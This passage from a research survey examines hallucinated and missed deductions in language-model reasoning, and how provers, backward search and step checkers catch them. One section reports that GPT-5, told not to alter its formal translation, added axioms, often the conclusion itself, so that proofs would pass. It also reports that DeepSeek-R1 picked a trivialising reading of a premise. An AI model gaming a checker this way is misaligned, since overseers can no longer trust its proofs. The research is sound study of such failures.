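| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

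The models made many errors even though they could give the relevant facts when asked directly. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but made little difference to the other two. Gemini had helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be fairly comparable with the others'.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between a correct association and a more familiar one. In their model, the odds of the wrong answer are roughly

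P(wrong) / P(correct) ≳ (π_wrong / π_correct) × (c_wrong / c_correct)

Here π is how common each association was in the training data, and c is how reliably it leads to its answer. If the misleading association was nine times as common and both were equally reliable, the model would favour the wrong answer by about nine to one. However, the derivation assumes that the wording of the question does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which partly builds in the conclusion that familiarity can override the question.

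Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural, because they could not measure how often each association appeared in the models' training data. In their tests, every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, so the models were not simply choosing the more famous one. They conclude that the misleading associations are more specific, for instance between a scientist and a particular award or institution.

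Hu and colleagues' second test, 500 questions about everyday choices, is closer to deduction because each question contains the decisive information. In one, an inspector is waiting at a test pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk without it. The model chose walking. Claude was wrong on 16.2% of the questions, GPT on 8.8%, Gemini on 3.6% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. They wrote the questions to include a tempting wrong answer, so these rates do not measure how often such mistakes happen in normal use.

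A model that chooses the wrong answer in these tests makes both errors. It misses the conclusion that the decisive fact supports and asserts one that the fact rules out.

Prior knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of invented facts in artificial logic problems. Providing the profiles nearly eliminated errors about scientists, and a logic problem always includes its premises. Chen and colleagues used made-up words such as "wozz" and "fum", which carry few associations. Vompa and Tammet's small models still hallucinated deductions, although they had no training on ordinary text.

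### Facts a model gets right in isolation

In long chains of reasoning, the surrounding text may also interfere with a model's use of facts it knows. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 mathematics problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, identified the first sentence that led to the error. If that sentence contradicted the problem or an earlier step, it counted as a context conflict. If it contained a factual or mathematical error, the larger model turned it into a separate question for the smaller one. The study treated a correct reply as evidence that the smaller model had known the fact, and an incorrect one as evidence of a gap in its knowledge.

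The standard version of Qwen3-4B solved 66.3% of the problems. Of its wrong answers, 68% began with an error on a fact the model got right in isolation, 21% with a context conflict and 11% with a knowledge gap. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the same traces, the share for facts the model got right in isolation fell to 59% and the share for context conflicts rose to 29%. The shares depend on the judge, but knowledge gaps were rare with both.

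Hu and colleagues conclude that the context misled the model. The model may instead have made a random slip that it did not repeat. In one trace, it listed the proper divisors of 220 correctly but added them up to 304 instead of 284. A model that gets such sums wrong 5% of the time would be right 95% of the time when asked again, even if the context had no effect. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could have the model repeat the step several times within the original trace and compare the error rate with that of the separate question.

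An experiment by Hu and colleagues provides better evidence that context matters. When they added irrelevant information to grade-school problems, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the standard model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for the reasoning version. The added text caused these drops, provided that it never changed the correct answer. A language model wrote the additions under instructions to mislead without affecting the solution, and any that did change the answer would exaggerate the drop.

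However, most of these errors are not invented premises. The closest category is context conflict, which includes misstating a condition of the problem. Hu and colleagues tried to reduce errors by giving more credit in training to steps that agreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Errors on facts the model knew fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all attempts, while context conflicts stayed about the same (7.1% before, 7.7% after). Inventing or misreading a premise may therefore have a different cause from getting a known fact wrong.

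### Grading that rewards guesses

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Guessing has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive to guess is why hallucinations persist. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

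They propose that tests state a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right would then expect to earn

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of success would earn 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average. (Kalai and colleagues list the penalty as 2, which does not fit their formula.)

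The calculation proves that such tests favour guessing, but not that they cause models to guess. For that, the tests would have to influence training, either directly or through developers' choices. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests a more direct route, in which the human raters and AI judges whose preferences shape a model's training favour confident answers. This is also an argument, but there is causal evidence that rewards affect abstention, since the models in the previous section learned to say "I don't know" when that earned points.

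The argument applies less well to deduction, where "unprovable" can be a correct answer. If half the queries are provable, a model that is guessing can expect 0.5 points per query whichever answer it gives, so the grading does not favour inventing a proof. The incentive is stronger when every problem asks for a proof, because giving up scores zero while an invented step might get past a careless grader. It is also stronger when the grader checks only the final answer, because an invented premise then loses no points if the answer happens to be right.

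Kalai and colleagues also explain how hallucinations arise before any such grading. They prove that a model's rate of generating invalid statements is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

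A deduction is different, because it follows from facts and rules that the model has in front of it. It fits better into what Kalai and colleagues call "poor models", where there is a pattern but the model does not capture it. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. For questions with C possible answers, exactly one of them correct, they prove that

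error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

where opt is the lowest error rate that any classifier built from that type of model could achieve. With two possible answers, the bound is simply opt. A type of model that cannot separate provable from unprovable queries with less than 10% error must therefore get at least 10% of its answers wrong. But the bound does not say whether it will invent proofs or miss them.

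Models can also hallucinate deductions without being rewarded for guessing. Vompa and Tammet's models did so even though they learned by copying correct traces and were not rewarded for their answers. An incentive against guessing can cause missed deductions. The models trained on restaurant prices, for example, learned to answer "Unknown" to everything.

### Testing the explanations by reordering the rules

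The six explanations predict different results when only the order of the rules changes. Most of them could also explain missed deductions.

| Explanation | Effect of putting the rules in proof order | How it could cause missed deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Using rules as listed | Fewer invented facts, if the missing premises are provable | The model loses track of a rule elsewhere in the list |
| Difficulty of stopping correctly | Little, because the number of rules is the same | The model stops without checking them all |
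| Statistical shortcuts | None, if the shortcut depends on counts | A provable query looks unprovable |
| Early choice of answer | Some, if order affects the first impression | The model leans towards "unprovable" |
| Prior knowledge | Little | A familiar conclusion displaces the correct one |
| Rewards for guessing | No direct effect | Abstaining or answering "unprovable" earns too much |

Chen and colleagues' results clearly support the first prediction for models released in 2023. Newer results are mixed. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of relations such as "in front of" and "behind". Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording them as well lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5, so these models were much more sensitive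 to the wording of the premises than to their order.

Average accuracy can change little even when many individual answers change. When the same study added irrelevant premises, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its average stayed almost the same. Shuffling could also change more answers than the average shows.

Order still made a significant difference in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), where models had to decide whether a set of logical conditions could all hold at once. For one type of problem, shuffling the conditions improved performance. The study attributes this to models committing too early to a misleading structure, which was sometimes suggested by placing related conditions together. If so, the order of the rules can cause errors in this way, and a tidy order is not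 always best. But this explanation is an interpretation of the accuracy results.

Two studies also found effects that a simple preference for proof order does not explain. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies, a kind of hallucinated deduction, in most models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type of inference, putting the specific premise before the general rule raised Code Llama 13B's performance from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. The preferred order therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the logic.

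Some of this sensitivity comes from training. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) describes a method that adds shuffled copies of the premises to the training data, so that the same conclusion appears with the premises in many orders. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that this improved reasoning. It also reports that models can give the same answer regardless of premise order while still representing the orders differently inside the network. A model that passes a shuffling test could therefore still be affected by premise order on harder problems.

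## Provers, backward chaining and step checkers

In all six explanations, the fault is inside the model, but developers can also stop unsupported steps from outside it. They can have a prover do the deductions for the model, have an ordinary program direct the search and ask the model only small questions, or have a checker test each step the model writes. All three methods can block hallucinated deductions, but deductions can still be missed with each one, sometimes because of the method itself.

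### Translating the problem for a prover

A prover is a program that applies exact rules of inference to statements in formal logic. Before a prover can work on ordinary text, a language model has to translate the sentences into formal logic.

The small theory from earlier sections has the facts a and b and the rules "a and b give c", "c gives d", "d and e give f", "f gives g" and "b gives h". Given a correct translation, a prover derives c, d and h but never f. If the model leaves out "c gives d" when translating, the prover reports that d doesn't follow. This is true of the translation but not of the problem, so the result is a missed deduction. If the model instead adds e to the facts, the prover derives f and g by valid proofs, but both are hallucinated deductions because e isn't in the problem.

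A translation can also break a chain even when it leaves nothing out. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. The prover treats these as two different relations.

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, tested this approach with GPT-4 on 182 problems from FOLIO, a collection that experts wrote in everyday English. Each problem's answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". GPT-4 translated each problem ten times, and the prover's most common verdict counted as the answer.

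| | Written reasoning | Translation and prover |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| Problems answered "uncertain" | 41% | 57% |
| Precision of "true" and "false" answers | 81% | 93% |
| Recall of "true" and "false" answers | 75% | 60% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the mix of errors did. Going by the percentages, wrong "true" or "false" answers fell from about 20 to about 5, while the number of true or false statements that GPT-4 failed to label correctly rose from about 29 to about 46.

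Olausson and colleagues explain that the translations often lost information but rarely added anything false. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The translation omitted that Harry is a person, so the prover could not derive that he gained knowledge. In another, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could not derive that the man was German.

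The second case is plainly a translation error. The first is debatable, because the text doesn't say that Harry is a person either. A strict logician might accept "uncertain", though most readers would not. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports the same disagreement in legal reasoning, where a prover often returned "neutral" on conclusions that language models accepted, because the translation lacked a bridging assumption. Asking the model to state these assumptions did not solve the problem. In one example, the translation then included return obligations and survival clauses that had no basis in the premise.

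### Newer models and longer proofs

Recent models gain little from a prover on the older tests. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared the two approaches in four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prover changed average accuracy across three standard tests by between −0.25 and +0.63 percentage points. The models were already close to 100% without it.

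On artificial problems that needed up to 17 steps, the prover helped more. These are the accuracies by correct answer:

| Steps | Method | True | False | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Written reasoning | 93.1% | 92.6% | 98.5% |
| 1–2 | Prover | 94.3% | 93.8% | 98.5% |
| 6–9 | Written reasoning | 73.2% | 59.0% | 97.4% |
| 6–9 | Prover | 81.5% | 65.4% | 99.1% |
| 14–17 | Written reasoning | 42.7% | 29.4% | 94.1% |
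| 14–17 | Prover | 58.3% | 56.5% | 98.3% |

At 14 to 17 steps, these percentages work out to 115 errors on the 181 true or false statements with written reasoning, and 77 with the prover. On the 119 undetermined statements, there were 7 errors with written reasoning and 2 with the prover. Some of the errors on true or false statements may have been mix-ups of "true" and "false", but the near-perfect accuracy on undetermined statements suggests that the usual mistake was to answer "undetermined". Most errors with either method therefore seem to be missed deductions.

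Here the prover reduced missed deductions, whereas in LINC it increased them. Proof length probably explains much of the difference. FOLIO's problems are short but written in varied English, so translating them caused more missed deductions than GPT-4's own reasoning did. In a 17-step proof, the model's reasoning causes more than the translation does.

The errors that remain with the prover probably come from translations that ran but were wrong. When the prover could not read a translation, Wang and colleagues guessed the answer at random, which would be wrong two times in three. There were only 2 errors on the undetermined statements, so such failures must have been rare there. The researchers attribute the decline with depth to predicates becoming harder to name consistently and rules becoming harder to fill in correctly.

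They also regard the prover's advantage as an upper bound. A program generated the problems in formal logic and a language model then put them into English, so they may be unusually easy to translate back into logic. The researchers then discarded problems on which the prover and a language model disagreed about the answer.

Four language models classified 169 of GPT-5's errors by how the written reasoning failed. Invented facts or constraints accounted for 8 of 15 errors in proofs of one or two steps, but 2 of 40 in proofs of 14 to 17 steps. In one of the deep problems, GPT-5 claimed that the text explicitly said Teresa creates a memorial garden, but the only person the text linked to memorial gardens was Amir. Most of the other errors were labeled "reasoning error", a category that covers invalid inferences, misread premises and wrong final choices. Because that category is so broad, the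 counts show that invented premises made up a smaller share of errors in long proofs, but they don't show whether hallucinated deductions did too.

A prover can also make a capable model much worse, evidently because a model that reasons well may still translate badly. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% on ProofWriter, a standard test, when it reasoned in words, but 45.0% when it had to translate for the prover. The same change improved Qwen3-32B's score from 90.2% to 95.0%.

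### When the same model translates and proves

LINC's prover searches for a proof by itself and cannot alter the premises. Newer models can also write the proof, in a language such as Lean, whose checker verifies that the proof follows from the stated axioms. The checker does not compare those axioms with the original text.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this gap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly did not exploit it when they wrote the translation and proof together. They answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of problems, and 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right.

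The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages and told the model not to change its translation in the second. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. These additions tended to follow failed proof attempts, much like the made-up steps in written proofs described earlier. In the two-stage setup, the precision of "true" and "false" answers was 70% to 91% across both models.

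A simple comparison of the two stages reveals an added axiom but not a mistranslation in the first stage, which was DeepSeek-R1's more common fault. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 noted that one reading of a premise would make the theorem trivial, then chose that reading. The proof was valid and the two stages agreed, but the translated premise did not match the text.

### Letting a model choose the premises

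A language model can help a prover without translating anything if the premises are already in formal logic. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) built such a system for syllogisms, which consist of statements that all, some or none of one group belong to another, or that some do not. Their prover is complete but slow, because it tries many combinations of statements. They trained T5 and GPT-4o-mini to pick out the few premises needed for a given conclusion from a knowledge base of about 40.

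The prover searches the selected premises first. If it finds no proof, it starts again with the whole knowledge base. A bad selection therefore wastes time but doesn't rule out a proof. With good selections, a typical proof took about 250 steps, compared with about 500,000 for the prover alone.

Both models picked exactly the right premises 94% of the time on new knowledge bases. Their accuracy was lower on proofs shorter or longer than those in training, and the wrong selections contained three kinds of error:

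| Error | How common it was | Effect on the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary premises | Four to six extra premises on average, when there were any | A slightly larger search |
| Missing premises only | 18–35% of the other wrong selections | The first search fails and the full search begins |
| Fabricated premises | 65–82% of the other wrong selections | A possible false proof, unless the system removes them |

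Selections with unnecessary premises still allowed a valid proof. Counting them as correct raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 9 points on proofs shorter than those in training, and by 2 points on longer ones.

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the models fabricated premises because they confused one pattern of proof with another. Suppose the knowledge base contains "all a are b" and "all a are c", which together prove "some b are c" because the logic assumes that at least one a exists. The model might instead try to use "some a are x" and "all x are c", and make up the second statement because it isn't in the knowledge base.

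The guarantee that the system never proves anything false depends on a filter that removes any selected statement outside the knowledge base before the first search. The researchers describe the selection as a subset of the knowledge base, which implies such a filter, but their published pseudocode does not include one. Their speed test would not have revealed a missing filter, because every conclusion in it was provable.

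### Working backwards from the query

A program can also control the search while the model works with ordinary sentences. *LAMBADA* starts from the query and asks what would prove it. It divides the work among four small tasks, and for each one it shows the language model a few worked examples. For the query d in the small theory, the search runs as follows:

1. *Fact check.* The model looks for d among the facts and doesn't find it.
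2. *Rule selection.* It looks for rules that conclude d and finds "c gives d".
3. *Goal decomposition.* It turns the rule's premise into a new goal, c.
4. The program repeats these tasks for c. No fact states it, but "a and b give c" concludes it, so the new goals are a and b. Both are facts, which proves c and therefore d.
5. *Sign agreement.* The model checks whether the rule supports the query or contradicts it. This matters when a rule concludes that something is *not* the case. Here the rule supports d, so the answer is "proved".

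For the query g, the search goes from g to f and from f to d and e. It proves d, but no fact or rule supplies e, so it returns "unknown". It never reaches h, which does not affect the answer because g does not depend on h.

This makes it harder for an invented step to enter the proof, because every branch has to end in a fact from the list. But a language model still does the fact check, and if it wrongly accepted e as a fact, the program would declare g proved.

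The search can miss deductions because it stops at a preset depth or because the model overlooks a rule. With a limit of one rule, for example, the search would stop at c and label d "unknown". Rule selection was the least accurate of the four tasks when the researchers tested each separately. Accordingly, the answers "proved" and "disproved" were mostly right, but a number of provable or disprovable queries were labelled "unknown".

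The model in these experiments was PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022. On ProofWriter problems of up to five steps that included unprovable queries, the backward search was 44% more accurate, in relative terms, than a written chain of reasoning from the same model.

In the manual analysis of 50 correctly answered problems mentioned earlier, only 14 of the written chains were valid. Another 24 relied on invented facts or rules, and the remaining 12 had other faults, mainly misread conjunctions and invalid steps. In one chain, the model had to show that the bear likes the cow and simply wrote that this was one of the given facts. In another, it used the rule that nice, green things are white to conclude that Charlie was white, although it had only the fact that Charlie was green. It then reached the correct conclusion that Charlie was nice, which it could have reached in one step with a different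 rule. The same analysis found that the backward search mostly produced valid proofs.

This sample can't show whether invented steps were more common than missed ones, because it included only queries that the premises proved or disproved and that the model answered correctly. A chain that stopped early and answered "unknown" would have been wrong, so it was excluded.

The researchers also compared the backward search with Selection-Inference, a forward method in which the model repeatedly picks some facts and rules and draws one conclusion from them. Among problems where that method wrongly answered "unknown", it had drawn five different conclusions in only 29% of cases and the same conclusion five times in 7%. Repetition used up its limited steps before it could finish the proof.

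Writing the chain of thought backwards did not bring the same benefit. When the researchers prompted PaLM to reason from the query to the facts in a single text, its proofs were worse than when it reasoned forwards. The benefit seems to come from having a program keep track of the open goals. Wang and colleagues describe a later system, SymBa, that gives more of the work to a program. A symbolic solver runs the backward search and calls the language model only when it needs a new premise.

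### Scoring each step by the sound steps before it

A step checker examines the reasoning a model produces without constraining how the model produces it. One difficulty is inherited errors, since a checker that assumes the earlier text is correct will approve g if f appears there, even if f is an error.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, address this with a method called ARES. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that a set of statements supports a given step, then proceeds like this:

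1. Start with the problem's facts and rules.
2. Estimate the probability p that the statements kept so far support the next step.
3. Keep the step with probability p, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue to the end of the trace, then repeat the whole process many times.
5. Give each step its average probability over all the runs.

In symbols, the score of step k after N runs is

τₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ E(Kᵢ, sₖ)

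where Kᵢ is the set of statements kept before step sₖ in run i, and E is the model's estimate that they support it.

In the trace c, d, f, g, the facts and rules support c and d, so a good model gives both a probability near 1. Step f lacks the premise e, so the model might give it 0.1. About a tenth of the runs would then keep f, and in those g follows with probability 1. Nothing supports g in the other runs, so its average score is also about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would reject both f and g.

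You et al. tested ARES on four sets of reasoning chains, with GPT-4o-mini as the estimator. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

| Test | ARES | Each step judged from all earlier text | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees (artificial rules) | 90.3% | 49.1% | 62.8% |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 63.3% | 42.8% | 53.0% |
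| DeltaBench (long reasoning chains) | 70.8% | 69.9% | 38.1% |
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 64.0% | 59.6% | 64.3% |

ARES has a large lead on ClaimTrees, where it stayed at 89% or above on chains of up to 50 steps. But these chains suit it particularly well, because the researchers removed one rule from the middle of each proof, which made every later step unsound. A checker that found the first bad step and rejected everything after it would get a perfect score. On the two tests that the researchers did not build, errors spread less, and ARES was about level with the best simpler method.

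ARES's results also depend on its estimator. With the small model Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees, at 72.3%. Qwen3-4B tended to accept whatever claim came next, which ARES cannot correct.

The "guarantees" in the paper's title do not cover such mistakes. They concern the number of runs. To keep all the scores of an m-step trace within ε of their true averages with probability at least 1 − δ, ARES needs

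N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ten steps and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 265. But the "true average" is the one the estimator would give after infinitely many runs. If the estimator confidently accepts a fallacy, more runs will only confirm that it does.

### Omissions that a step checker cannot reveal

A checker can create missed deductions by rejecting correct steps. Under ARES, wrongly discarding a step also removes support for the steps that build on it. Suppose each of ten correct steps depends on the one before, and the estimator gives each a 95% probability when its premise is present and zero otherwise. The last step then scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a strict threshold would reject it.

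A prover can check individual steps more exactly, as in Zheng and colleagues' method, but each step must first be translated for it. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), which applies this idea to proofs about computer programs, reports that the translating model sometimes left out a condition established earlier. The prover can then reject a correct step.

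Even a perfect step checker has nothing to say about a deduction the model never wrote:

| Query | Trace | Answer | Steps rejected | Provable facts not derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | c, d, f, g | provable | f, g | h |
| g | c, d | unprovable | none | h |
| d | h | unprovable | none | c, d |

In the first trace, the checker can reject f because f appears in a step. It cannot detect that h is missing, because no step mentions h, but this omission does not affect the answer about g. In the third trace, however, the model stopped too early and got the answer wrong, even though every deduction it wrote was correct.

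To catch that error, a program has to check whether any rule could still add a new fact when the reasoning stops. In the third trace, the rule "a and b give c" could still add c. The check is easy here because the rules are few and explicit, and ARBOR could detect abandoned solutions because its puzzles had equally exact rules. A checker of ordinary prose usually has no complete list of rules to search.
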